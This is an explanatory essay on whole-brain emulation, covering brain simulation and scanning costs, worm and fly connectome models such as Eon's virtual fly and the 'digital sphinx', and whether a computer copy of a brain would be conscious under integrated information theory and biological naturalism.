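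A larger run followed in September 2026. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu et al., 2026) reports simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Together the nodes sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, only about 1% of their theoretical peak.

Small messages are one reason such programs run so far below a machine's peak performance. When a neuron fires, the computer has to notify every node that holds one of its targets, and the average message was only 357 bytes. Network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes, so messages this small would use about 4% of the available capacity. Feng and colleagues partly solved this by bundling messages that were heading the same way. Because real nerve signals take time to arrive, the team could also send many messages early, while the processors were busy with other work.

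The model is still very simple, with point neurons and synapses that never change. Its wiring comes from MRI data that divide the brain into about 20,000 blocks and give the probability that a neuron in one block connects to another block. The computer then draws individual synapses at random using those probabilities. In a sample of 5,638 neurons, firing was steadier in the version meant to represent a healthy brain than in the one meant to represent epilepsy.

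The most important point for uploading is that the program saves memory in a way an upload never could. Its synapses are random and fixed, so the computer can regenerate the same ones from a short procedure each time a neuron fires instead of storing them. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of what it had been. A real person's synapses hold her memories and skills, can't be generated by a short procedure, and change whenever she learns something. The Shenzhen run shows only that computers can handle a human-sized level 4 network that isn't a copy of a particular person.

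Simulations with more detailed neurons have so far been of much smaller brains. The record that Feng and colleagues cite is a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with 9 million biophysical neurons and 26 billion synapses, which ran on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. A human brain has almost 10,000 times as many neurons, and nobody has come close to simulating one at level 5.

### Scanning the brain

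The price of a scan depends much less on the level of detail. The workshop participants thought that a single resolution would do for levels 4, 5 and 6, with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and so are the narrow necks of the spines on which many synapses sit. A scan has to resolve these to trace the wiring, and a scan that can do so also shows the shape of every branch, which a modeller needs to divide a neuron into compartments. So the basic images would cost the same whether the builder chose the least demanding of these levels or one that takes ten million times as much computing power to run.

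Collecting these images would still take a lot of equipment and time. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a scan of a human brain would contain over 10²¹ voxels. In their scenario, 1,000 electron microscopes with 1,000 beams each would image only the most intricate tenth of the brain at full resolution and finish in just under four years. They thought such microscopes might exist within ten years. The best ones now have 91 beams and, after allowing for downtime, image 100 to 200 million voxels a second, compared with the billion they assumed in their roadmap.

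Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of these machines would take about four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so at the same rate it would take around 190,000 machine-years. Each machine costs $500,000 to $10 million to buy, and about as much again to maintain over three to five years. If each machine lasts five years, imaging a human brain would cost roughly $40 billion to $800 billion. Imaging only a tenth of it at full resolution would greatly reduce that cost.

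Expansion microscopy may turn out cheaper. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches it evenly, so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve details that used to require an electron microscope. In 2025, a version called LICONN reached a resolution of about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. It ran on a standard microscope and took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. At that speed, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. But Zanichelli and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is the microscope rather than tissue preparation, so faster optics could let the method match electron microscopy. If microscopes were fifty times faster at the same resolution, 18,000 of them could image a human brain in a year.

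The bigger attraction of expanded tissue is that it can take fluorescent labels that mark particular proteins, while electron microscopes show shapes in shades of grey. The LICONN team labelled proteins on both sides of the synapse, which let them tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones. They also labelled a protein that reveals gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between cells, which are hard to find with an electron microscope.

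A builder may need some of these labels even at level 4. Many synapses are "silent" because they lack a certain receptor, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that these look the same as working synapses in an electron microscope image. A copy built from shapes alone might therefore switch on connections that were off in the original. Sandberg and Bostrom say that sharper images are of limited use beyond level 5, and that scanners would have to map proteins, metabolites and the like. This is in tension with the workshop's view that one resolution would be enough up to level 6. The resolution may be enough, but the images would lack most of the information that level 6 adds.

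Each stain marks one kind of molecule or a small group of them, and the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of colours. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a one-year scan of a human brain would produce 600 terabits of data a second in greyscale and 18,000 in 30 colours. Compression could reduce the larger figure to about 140, which is less than the output of the Large Hadron Collider's detectors after filtering. Each round of staining also adds microscope time, though one round can include several colours.

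So 30 stains might cost up to 30 times as much as one, and a hundred up to a hundred times as much. Some stains may be avoidable. The LICONN team trained a neural network to predict where certain synaptic proteins were from the structural image alone, and each prediction that proves reliable removes the need for a stain. But Schons warns that modellers could need hundreds of molecular labels to get a neuron's activity right. Even then, the cost of scanning would rise far less steeply than the cost of running the model.

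### From images to a wiring diagram

Until recently, the most expensive step was turning the images into a connectome. Software traces the neurons but makes mistakes, such as splitting one cell in two or joining two cells together. A person needs about 40 hours to correct the nearby branches of a single large neuron from a mouse's cortex. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that human proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

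PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google Research, made proofreading about 84 times faster in tests. It learned what real neurons look like from thousands of corrected examples, and it rejects joins that would produce an implausible shape. If that speedup held for a whole mouse brain, it would cut the Wellcome figure to between $80 million and $250 million.

Schons expects proofreading to become almost fully automatic within a few years. He estimates that the first mouse connectome would then cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, though he gives $100 million elsewhere in the essay. For a human connectome he multiplies by about a thousand, which gives roughly $100 billion for the first and tens of billions for each later one, once the microscopes are paid for.

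These numbers are hard to reconcile with his estimates for complete emulations. He suggests about $1 billion for the first convincing mouse emulation, in the 2030s, and tens of billions for the first human emulation, by the late 2040s. The mouse connectome would cost a fraction of the mouse emulation, as expected, but the human connectome would cost more than the whole emulation that depends on it. Most likely, his connectome figure uses today's prices for microscopes and storage, while his emulation figure allows for twenty years of progress. He also says that the emulation could easily cost ten times more than he expects, which would make it more expensive than the connectome.

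Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains and to resemble nobody in particular, so neither of his emulation figures is for an upload. A copy of a specific person would require a scan of that person's brain, at full price.

### Measuring the rules and fitting the model

The cost of the component rules depends on the number of kinds of part rather than the number of parts. Sandberg and Bostrom mention that there might be as many as 10,000 types of neuron. The standard way to study a type is to press a fine glass pipette against a living cell and record its currents, which costs a laboratory that already has the equipment $200 to $500 a day. If every type took a hundred days, the total would be at most $500 million, which is very little compared with the cost of a human scan.

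Those recordings would cover how a neuron responds from one moment to the next. Learning the rules for how it changes over hours and days would probably cost far more. To see which molecules have changed inside a neuron, experimenters usually have to kill it, so they get one reading per cell, at one moment. They would need to grow huge numbers of neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways and kill each one at a chosen time. Nobody knows whether an emulation needs closer to a million readings or a hundred million. At $100 a reading, the cost would range from $100 million to $10 billion.

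Finer detail should in principle make the rules easier to work out, since level 10 needs little beyond known physics, but this doesn't help much yet. Simulations that track individual atoms usually cover billionths of a second and reach a few millionths at best, while ion channels often take thousandths of a second or longer to open and close.

Fitting is the hardest cost to estimate. The modeller has to adjust the settings that the scan leaves open, such as how quickly a neuron recovers after firing, until the model's activity matches the recordings. Schons estimates that a fairly simple neuron may have up to 10,000 settings; at that rate a human brain would have nearly 10¹⁵. Each round of adjustment requires running the model again, so a model that is more expensive to run is also more expensive to fit. Taking 10,000 hours of running purely as an illustration, a fit on the 20,000 GPUs from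 earlier would cost $400 million. Zanichelli and colleagues looked for reliable figures on fitting but left it out of their estimates because the costs vary too much from case to case.

The recordings also cost money. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and then scanned the same animal's brain. That dataset has cost more than $10 million since 2019. The best optical methods can record about a million neurons in a mouse, some 20 times a second. Schons thinks a full recording of a human brain would have to measure every neuron 200 times a second, which comes to 17 trillion measurements a second. He doesn't expect anyone to make a full recording of a mammal's brain in the near future. The price of fitting a human emulation therefore depends mostly on whether researchers can learn to read the settings from a scan of dead tissue.

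## How much must be understood even for a brute-force copy?

A connectome is a wiring map, and a computer can't simulate a brain from it alone. The builder must also supply the strength of each synapse and whether it excites or inhibits, how each type of cell responds to its inputs, the chemical signals that travel outside synapses, and the rules by which all of these change as the animal learns.

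Some of this is hard to read off the map. Modellers usually guess a connection's sign (whether it excites or inhibits) from the transmitter that the sending neuron releases. But Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* that many mammalian neurons release both excitatory and inhibitory transmitters. In the worm *C. elegans*, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide. The same wiring can also work in several ways. In a crab's stomach, neuromodulators strengthen some connections and so select one working circuit from several possible ones.

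### Fast responses and slow changes

Neuroscientists know much more about what a neuron will do in the next few milliseconds than about how it will change over the next week. Experimenters can test a living cell's fast responses repeatedly with an electrode. The standard equations for the ion channels behind these responses date from 1952.

Slow changes are much harder to observe. A synapse can strengthen or weaken over minutes or hours, new synapses form and old ones disappear over days, and a cell can switch genes on or off and behave differently from then on. Learning the rules that govern these changes would require watching the same synapses in a working brain for days, at a resolution that only destructive methods now reach. Neurons in a dish can be measured repeatedly, but they don't receive the signals they would get in a brain.

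Experimenters can also miss a slow rule altogether. Steven Byrnes gives the example of an animal that eats something new, feels sick a few hours later and avoids that food from then on. It doesn't learn this if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. The explanation seems to lie in the insular cortex, where a new taste sets off two chemical processes after 15 to 30 minutes. One dies away after about three hours and the other after about eight. An experimenter who assumed that neurons respond only to the last few seconds couldn't make sense of her data.

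A copy with no slow rules couldn't form new memories, so its makers would soon notice. Slightly wrong rules could be harder to catch, because the copy would pass its early tests and then, over weeks, begin to learn and forget differently from the original.

### A worm with 300 neurons

*C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, is the obvious place to test brute-force copying. Biologists published its wiring in 1986 after fifteen years of work, and an ordinary computer can run a model of that size. Yet nobody has built a faithful emulation of the worm, and most of the reasons Zanichelli and colleagues give are gaps in the data about its parts.

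The 1986 map combined tissue from several animals, so it doesn't show the wiring of any one worm. Later maps of single worms suggest that 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. These maps also often miss gap junctions.

Recordings of neural activity are less complete. Nobody has recorded 90% of the worm's neurons at once. One of the larger datasets covers about 150 neurons in the head, for 16 minutes per worm, at fewer than two readings a second. Electrodes take readings much faster, but from only one or a few cells at a time, in a dissected, immobilised worm. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, had electrode recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels and had to estimate the others from related channels in other species.

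Even with better recordings, a model built only from the synaptic wiring would probably have failed. Randi and colleagues used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 worms and watched which other neurons responded. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Then they ran the same experiment on a computer model built from the connectome, with standard assumptions about whatever the wiring doesn't specify. The model's predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair.

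The mismatch might have come from the synapse strengths, which the team had to guess. The team therefore used a computer to find the strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding connections. The agreement improved but remained poor. This doesn't prove that the map was missing connections, because the model still simplified how neurons respond, but it gave the team a reason to look for them.

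Part of the explanation is signalling outside synapses. Worm neurons release small molecules called neuropeptides, which drift through the body to cells with the right receptors. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the model predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it, but all three responded strongly. These responses shrank or vanished in mutant worms that can't release peptides normally. Another 53 pairs of neurons seem to communicate only this way, and some peptide signals take less than a second.

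This result has limits. The worms were immobilised, and the genetic changes that made the experiment possible also made them sluggish. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses better than it predicted normal worms' responses, but still poorly, so peptides can't be the whole explanation. Peptides may also matter less for fast signalling in a human brain, because they have to drift much further.

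Researchers have started to fill the gap. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023) produced a draft map of this "wireless" network by combining data on which cells make which peptides and receptors with tests of which peptides activate which receptors. But in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that included neuropeptides. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models only a core group of neurons involved in movement, stimulates each one in turn, and compares the simulated responses with those that Randi's team measured.

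The most complete worm model so far is probably BAAIWorm, from 2024. It represents 136 neurons, each divided into segments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, with 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five of the neurons against electrode recordings and chose settings for the rest by grouping them with neurons of similar function. They then adjusted the synapses until the activity of pairs of model neurons rose and fell together much as it does in recordings. The network controls a simulated body with 96 muscles, which senses its surroundings and zigzags towards a chemical that attracts it. This is one behaviour of an animal that also sleeps, learns and searches for food in several different ways.

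Some researchers have tried to predict the worm's activity from recordings alone, without modelling its biology. Networks trained on data from 284 worms can predict about the next 20 seconds. Going by how accuracy improved with more data, predicting about two minutes would take data from around 8,400 worms.

### One rule for a whole fly brain

The fruit fly gives brute force much better support. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published the model that Eon Systems later used, with about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million synaptic connections. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, write out its rules in full. Every neuron has a voltage *v* and an input *g*, which change as follows:

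τₘ d*v*/d*t* = *v*₀ − *v* + *g*,  τₛ d*g*/d*t* = −*g*

Here *v*₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and the time constants τₘ and τₛ are 20 and 5 milliseconds. So *v* follows the input *g* and leaks back to rest, while *g* fades about four times as fast. A neuron fires when *v* passes −45 millivolts, then resets and does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds. Its signal reaches the next neuron 1.8 milliseconds later. For each synapse between them, the signal raises that neuron's *g* by 0.275 millivolts if the sender is excitatory, or lowers it by the same amount if the sender is inhibitory. Under these equations, a neuron at rest needs signals through about 160 excitatory synapses at the same moment to fire.

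Shiu's team adjusted only one of these numbers, the 0.275, until sugar-sensing neurons activated the motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. The others came from earlier fly models and recordings. The model ignores the shapes of neurons and their different ion channels. It also leaves out most of what makes a hungry fly act differently from a full one, including hormones and learning.

Even so, the model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions, according to Minnick and colleagues. Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, reported that the model was 91% accurate, while an announcement carried by Human Progress gave 95%. Both figures cover only a few well-studied behaviours.

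Minnick's team tested where this approach stops working. They applied the same rules to a newer connectome of 172,433 neurons that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. They set pass criteria in advance, then stimulated 15 pathways whose effects biologists already knew. Seven passed, four failed and four worked only with some qualification or extra help. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump couldn't activate its muscle until the team added an electrical connection by hand, because the connectome records only chemical synapses. Steering neurons turn a fly partly by reducing activity on one side of its body, but the model had no background activity to reduce.

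The model reproduced the sense of smell less accurately. Each odour activated 68% of the Kenyon cells, which store memories of smells, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, and two quite different odours produced almost the same response. The main cause was a loop of neurons that kept exciting each other once active. To bring the response into a realistic range, the team had to cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of the value inferred from the map.

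This mistake also corrupted learning. The team added a rule that weakened certain Kenyon cell synapses whenever the team gave a punishment signal. The simulated flies learned to avoid an odour, but they learned it just as well from punishment with no odour present, because most of the Kenyon cells were firing all the time. After the correction, they learned only when odour and punishment came together. So a reasonable learning rule can still produce meaningless results if one of the fast settings is wrong.

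### The uploaded fly and the digital sphinx

In early March 2026, Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video of a virtual fly that walked through a sandpit, groomed itself and ate, next to a display of flickering neurons. A couple of days later Andregg announced that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly, and the posts got millions of views.

According to Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (10 March 2026), the program alternates between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. Events such as touching sugar or collecting virtual dust activate the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's model. The program then reads a few of the descending neurons, which carry commands down from the brain and number more than a thousand in a real fly. One sets the forward speed, a pair called DNa01 and DNa02 steers, and others start grooming or feeding.

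Separate controllers, not the brain model, move the legs, and engineers had already trained them to imitate real flies. Eon compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let you predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. The company chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body, and calls the visual activity in the model "decorative" because it hardly influences what the fly does. It also says the demonstration doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

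The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the body hid the brain model's faults. A body that can already walk can turn a badly timed signal into a normal step, so even signals from a random number generator could make it look like a fly. The environment was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing to do at each moment.

Neuroscientists at the University of Washington had been working on a more vivid version of this criticism since December, before the video came out. The Transmitter reports that Eon had approached two of them, Brunton and John Tuthill, about a collaboration the year before, but none followed. In *The digital sphinx*, their team put the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, into the body of a fly. They kept the worm network's settings fixed and added an artificial neural network that passed the fly's sensations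 to the worm's neurons and turned the worm's output into leg movements. The fly learned to walk after they trained the added network by trial and error, rewarding it when the legs moved like a real fly's.

### Did the wiring do the work?

A simulated animal's behavior depends on its wiring, its body and the interface between them. Training the interface can compensate for wiring that has nothing to do with the animal, so realistic walking is very weak evidence that the wiring is right, or even that it contributes anything. Eon's fly used hand-chosen links instead of a trained interface, but its walking still came from trained controllers.

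The sphinx experiment doesn't show that the worm's wiring was useless either. The team suggested that a random network would have done as well, but a reviewer complained that they hadn't tried one. Two other reviewers pointed out that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the trained network might have transferred a real rhythm from the worm to the legs.

Settling this question requires keeping the interface fixed and changing only the wiring. Minnick and colleagues did this with a simulated fly whose interface used two fixed rules and no training. With its real wiring, the fly reached 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas. When they shuffled the connections, changing each neuron's partners but keeping the number and signs of its connections, the fly reached 18%. This is much better evidence than a video, because a fixed interface can't adapt to the wrong wiring.

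But the wiring did less than the headline figure suggests. One of the fixed rules set the fly's turning direction by comparing the odour on its left and right, and the brain supplied only a number for how attractive the odour was. In a smaller arena, the fly stopped finding food when the team removed its mushroom body, the region that contains the Kenyon cells. When they set the attractiveness number by hand to a suitable constant, the fly found every source again.

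Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, simulating the leg circuits from two fly connectomes and comparing them with rewired versions. Rhythm was easy to produce. For one connectome, 19 of 40 rewired networks could produce a stronger rhythm than the real one. So even if the sphinx's rhythm did come from the worm, many other networks could probably have produced one.

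The rewired networks, however, coordinated opposing muscles less well than the real one. On a scale where 1 means perfect alternation, the real network scored 0.31 and no rewired version scored above 0.15. In the other connectome, the figures were 0.17 and 0.08. The real wiring contains many neurons that excite one muscle group while inhibiting its opposite, a pattern that none of the rewired networks had. When the team swapped inputs between opposing groups, the rhythm continued but the muscles pulled against each other. *The cyborg fly* (2026), which runs two connectomes of the whole fly nervous system in simulated bodies, also finds that reflexes survive when engineers replace the parts that move the body, but coordination still needs artificial stand-ins.

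The risk is greater for an upload than for a fly. Chalmers's argument that a copy would have the original's experience applies only if the copy has the same functional organisation, and the sphinx walks like a fly without having a fly's organisation. Similarly, an interface trained on a person's speech and habits could make a copy behave like that person even if it lacked the same organisation. To rule this out, its makers would have to compare activity inside the copy with activity inside the original brain.

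### Different settings, same activity

A simulation that matches a circuit's activity may still have the wrong settings for its synapses and cells. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a three-neuron model of the circuit that makes a lobster's stomach contract rhythmically, varying the synapse strengths and cell properties. Many versions produced almost the same rhythm with very different settings.

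This happens because one setting can make up for another. Suppose the response at a synapse equals the number of receptors multiplied by the strength of each. Twenty receptors of strength 3 and thirty of strength 2 both give a response of 60, so you can't tell from a recording of the response which pair the animal has. If the synapse then gains ten more receptors as the animal learns, the first response rises to 90 and the second only to 80. A modeller who chose the wrong pair wouldn't notice the mistake until the copy had learned something.

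BAAIWorm may well have this problem. Its makers adjusted the synapses until the activity looked right, and a quite different set of strengths might have given equally good results. More recordings of the same kind would help only a little. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend stimulating or silencing particular neurons and watching how the rest respond, because settings that produce the same activity in normal conditions will often produce different activity when the system is disturbed. Experimenters can do this in worms and flies, but not neuron by neuron throughout a human brain, and certainly not in a preserved one.

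If many settings produce the same activity, a brute-force builder can use any that keep the copy behaving like the original, without finding the original brain's exact settings. The match must also hold when the copy is frightened, tired or learning, and she will have the least data for those conditions.

### Does uploading require reverse engineering?

Byrnes thinks that if uploading ever happens, scientists will first have to work out what the brain's circuits are for and how its learning algorithms work. Hanson thinks good models of the brain's parts would be enough. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist and co-founder of Carboncopies, also thinks that understanding the parts is enough.

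Byrnes's main argument is that when a model built from the parts up behaves wrongly, someone who doesn't know what the circuit is supposed to do can't fix it, because they can't tell what is missing, or even whether anything is. His best example is a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that release oxytocin in bursts every few minutes during breastfeeding, which makes the milk flow. What these neurons do is easy to describe, but Gareth Leng and other researchers took decades to reproduce the bursts from the properties of the individual cells, and their 2008 model had to include chemicals released from dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. It took this long even though the neurons are unusually easy to study and the researchers knew exactly what they were trying to reproduce.

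Byrnes also doubts that the brain's parts are simpler than the whole. He thinks there may be about as many kinds of part as kinds of circuit, whereas people tend to imagine a few kinds of neuron that evolution has arranged into a huge variety of circuits. He puts the number of different circuits at no more than a few thousand, because only about 20,000 genes have to specify the entire body. This argument from genes is weak, since genes work in combination and a small number of them can produce a great many designs. His point about the parts is better, because if there are as many as 10,000 types of neuron, brute force has no obvious advantage over understanding the circuits. Still, laboratories can study cell types in parallel by a standard procedure, and no such procedure exists for discovering what a circuit is for.

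Nobody has ever had good data on all of the worm's parts, so Hanson's 1994 bet that such data would be enough remains untested. The lack of a faithful emulation therefore supports Byrnes less than it seems to, even though the worm has the simplest well-mapped nervous system and its wiring was published eight years before Hanson's bet. Randi's team also discovered which neurons depend on peptides without a theory of how the worm makes decisions, by stimulating cells and comparing normal worms with mutants.

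The repair of the fly's sense of smell falls between the two positions. Minnick's team could tell that 68% was wrong only because other researchers had measured the right figure in living flies. That figure is a fact about the whole circuit, which the team could not have learned from descriptions of single neurons. But they could have made the same correction without knowing why the fly's brain keeps so few of these cells active. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Byrnes's: builders need to know what normal activity looks like at every scale, but they don't always need to know what it is for.

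Koene's own Carboncopies Foundation expects builders to have this kind of knowledge. It suggests checking whether a digital fly has the same internal compass as a real one, and the same rhythms in the circuits that generate movement. Builders can run those checks only because biologists have already discovered the compass and the rhythm circuits.

Part of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means. In 2023, a group of worm researchers proposed to reverse engineer the whole nervous system by measuring how every neuron's output depends on its inputs, over thousands of hours of experiments. Hanson would call that understanding the parts. Byrnes uses the word more ambitiously, to mean explaining what the circuits achieve.

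For worms and flies, Hanson and Koene are probably right, because experimenters can stimulate and record almost anything and correct the model until it matches. Byrnes's case is much stronger for humans. Nobody can record every neuron in a living person, so builders will often have no measurement to compare the copy with, and knowing what a circuit is supposed to do may be the only way to notice an error in the copy. They would need to know how healthy circuits behave, but they could learn that without finding out which circuits produce experience.

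## Would a perfect computer copy be conscious at all?

Suppose a computer model contains every part of a woman's brain that affects what the brain does, and its activity matches the original's as closely as anyone can measure. The brute-force argument concludes that this copy has her experience, but it assumes that anything carrying out the same operations as her brain would feel what she feels. Some philosophers and neuroscientists reject this assumption and hold substrate-dependent theories, on which the hardware also matters. If one of these theories is true, the copy could feel nothing despite being a perfect model, and it would still say that it felt fine.

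### Storms and calculators

John Searle gave the most famous version of this objection. A computer that simulates a hurricane doesn't get wet inside, so why expect a computer that simulates a brain to have experiences?

Chandaria and colleagues reply that simulating some things produces the real thing. A program that imitates a desktop calculator's logic gates really does add 2 and 2. Digital currency is also real currency, though a digital tikka masala isn't a real tikka masala. A simulated hurricane lacks the moving air and water that make up a hurricane, while a simulated calculator carries out the steps that make up addition. So Searle's argument works if consciousness is like wetness and fails if it is like addition, but the argument gives no reason to favor either possibility.

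Other people reply that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth points out that this assumes simulated people can feel things, which is the question at issue. He is right, but the calculator example doesn't prove that an emulation would be conscious either, because it shows only that some things survive being turned into software.

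Dividing a simulated atmosphere into smaller boxes may improve a storm forecast, but it doesn't make the computer wet. If consciousness is like wetness, adding proteins and then single molecules to a brain model brings it no closer to being conscious. A more detailed model could, however, deal with the earlier worry about ATP.

### A circuit and the computer that imitates it

Integrated information theory (IIT) gives a more exact reason for doubting that an emulation would be conscious. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed it in 2004, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, it requires "physical, not merely functional, integration". Tononi starts with features he thinks every experience has: it exists for the person having it, is specific, forms a single whole, and has definite limits and a structure. He concludes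 that a physical system needs a certain pattern of causes and effects among its own parts to have matching features.

In outline, the calculation goes like this:

1. Describe the system as units that are each on or off, and work out which states can follow each possible state, and how probably.
2. Find the way of cutting the system into parts that makes the least difference to how its present state constrains its past and future. The size of that difference is its integrated information, φₛ.
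3. Do the same for every other set of units, including larger units made by grouping small ones. The set with the highest φₛ is a "complex", and only complexes have experiences.
4. Work out what each group of units inside the complex causes, what causes it, and how these causes and effects overlap. The resulting structure is the experience, and a total called Φ measures how much consciousness there is.

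If two units, A and B, each copy the other's last state, any cut between them makes a difference. If A affects B but B never affects A, cutting the link from B to A loses nothing, so φₛ is zero. For the same reason, a network in which signals only travel forwards has no consciousness on this theory, however clever its output.

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024), which Tononi co-authored, applies the theory to a very small computer. Several of the same people repeat the example in a research proposal, *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025). The computer has 117 units and simulates a system of four units, P, Q, R and S, which has 16 possible states. Four registers hold the current states of P, Q, R and S, and other registers hold a table of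 which state follows which. A selector circuit uses the table to find the next state, which waits in a buffer until a clock lets the registers change. The computer needs eight updates to simulate one step of the original system, but the two go through the same sequence of states for as long as they run.

Their causal structures are very different. The four-unit system forms a single complex, with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a φₛ of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. The team then replaced the original with a different four-unit system and changed the computer's program to match. The new system's causal structure was quite unlike the old one's, but the computer's stayed much the same. Grouping the computer's parts into larger units didn't reproduce the simulated system's causal structure.

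The difference comes from how the parts affect each other. In the original, the units act on one another directly, while in the computer, the register for P can affect the register for Q only through shared circuits that everything else must also pass through. Marshall and colleagues argue that a bigger computer of this design would have the same bottlenecks, however complicated the system it simulated. Findlay and colleagues therefore conclude that a digital computer might simulate all the neurons in your brain without having your experience.

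### Should we believe the theory?

The circuit shows what follows from IIT but can't show that IIT is true. The evidence for the theory comes from studies of people. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, yet we don't seem to need it for consciousness, and its circuits are mostly separate modules in which signals run one way. A clinical test also sends a magnetic pulse into the brain and measures how complex the electrical response is. It reliably separates conscious from unconscious states in sleep, under anaesthesia and after brain injury. Marshall and colleagues count this as a successful prediction, though they acknowledge that proponents of many newer theories also claim to explain it. The test doesn't help us decide whether computers are conscious, because a good enough emulation would give the same complex response to a simulated pulse.

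IIT also implies that some very simple machines are conscious. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that a simple circuit for correcting errors in data would be far more conscious than any human if it were large enough. Tononi replied in the 14-page "Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider (or, the conscious grid)". He accepted that a large, simple grid could be conscious, and pointed out that seeing a blank wall is a rich experience of space that takes no intelligence. His position is consistent, but anyone who finds a conscious grid harder to believe than a conscious emulation has a good reason to reject IIT.

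Critics also argue that nobody could test the part of IIT that matters here. For any network with feedback, an engineer can design a larger one without feedback that gives the same outputs over a limited time. Under IIT, the first is conscious and the second is not, but both would give the same answers to every question an experimenter asked. The same problem arises with the four-unit circuit and its computer. Supporters of IIT reply that scientists should test a theory on people, who we know are conscious, and then extend it to machines. This is reasonable, but it works only if the tests on people support IIT over rival theories that agree with it about people and disagree with it about computers.

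A functionalist can reply more directly that in an emulation, if simulated neuron A had not fired, simulated neuron B would not have fired either. That looks like the same causal relation as in the brain, even though it runs through a processor and memory. Supporters of IIT deny that it counts. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a simulation has no causal structure of its own because it is virtual, and only the physical computer has one. But nothing obvious about experience requires causes to be direct. Chandaria and colleagues describe a variant of IIT that measures integration in the program's abstract organisation instead of the hardware, and an accurate emulation would satisfy that variant.

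This dispute also exposes a gap in the argument from replacing neurons one at a time. The process ends with a silicon brain wired like the original, which IIT could count as conscious. To reach an ordinary emulation, the surgeons would then have to move the work of all those chips into one central computer. Chalmers could argue that this step makes no difference either, since the person's behaviour would never change. A supporter of IIT would say that the experience disappears during the move, and would have to accept that the person sincerely goes on describing it.

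### Does a mind have to be alive?

Seth defends a version of biological naturalism in which only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He doesn't insist that life must be based on carbon. In his view, what a brain does is hard or impossible to separate from what it is.

Some of Seth's evidence concerns how neurons work. Nitric oxide carries signals in the brain and passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Neurons also seem to fire some of their spikes to keep damaging chemicals from building up, which ties their signalling to their metabolism. These are good reasons to doubt that a chip could stand in for a living neuron, but much weaker objections to an emulation, which can store the amount of nitric oxide at each point as a number. This would take more computation, but Seth accepts that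 a computer can simulate any mechanism at least approximately.

Seth's positive argument is the one that threatens emulation. It starts with predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by guessing the causes of its sensory signals and correcting the guess when it is wrong. Some of these guesses are about the body and serve mainly to keep it alive. For instance, your blood pressure rises when you stand up so that you don't faint. Seth thinks that emotions, and the feeling of being a self, may depend on this kind of regulation. He traces it down to single cells, which constantly rebuild their own materials and boundaries, something computers don't do. He connects these ideas through the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how living systems resist falling into disorder, and suggests that metabolism and perception may in some physical sense minimise the same quantity.

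The weak point is the move from "keeping the body alive shapes what we feel" to "only living things can feel". An emulation with a simulated body would also predict its own heartbeat and keep its simulated blood pressure within limits. To deny that it feels anything, Seth has to say that simulated regulation isn't enough because nothing is really keeping itself alive. That may be true, but it repeats the storm argument with metabolism in place of water. He admits that he "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether".

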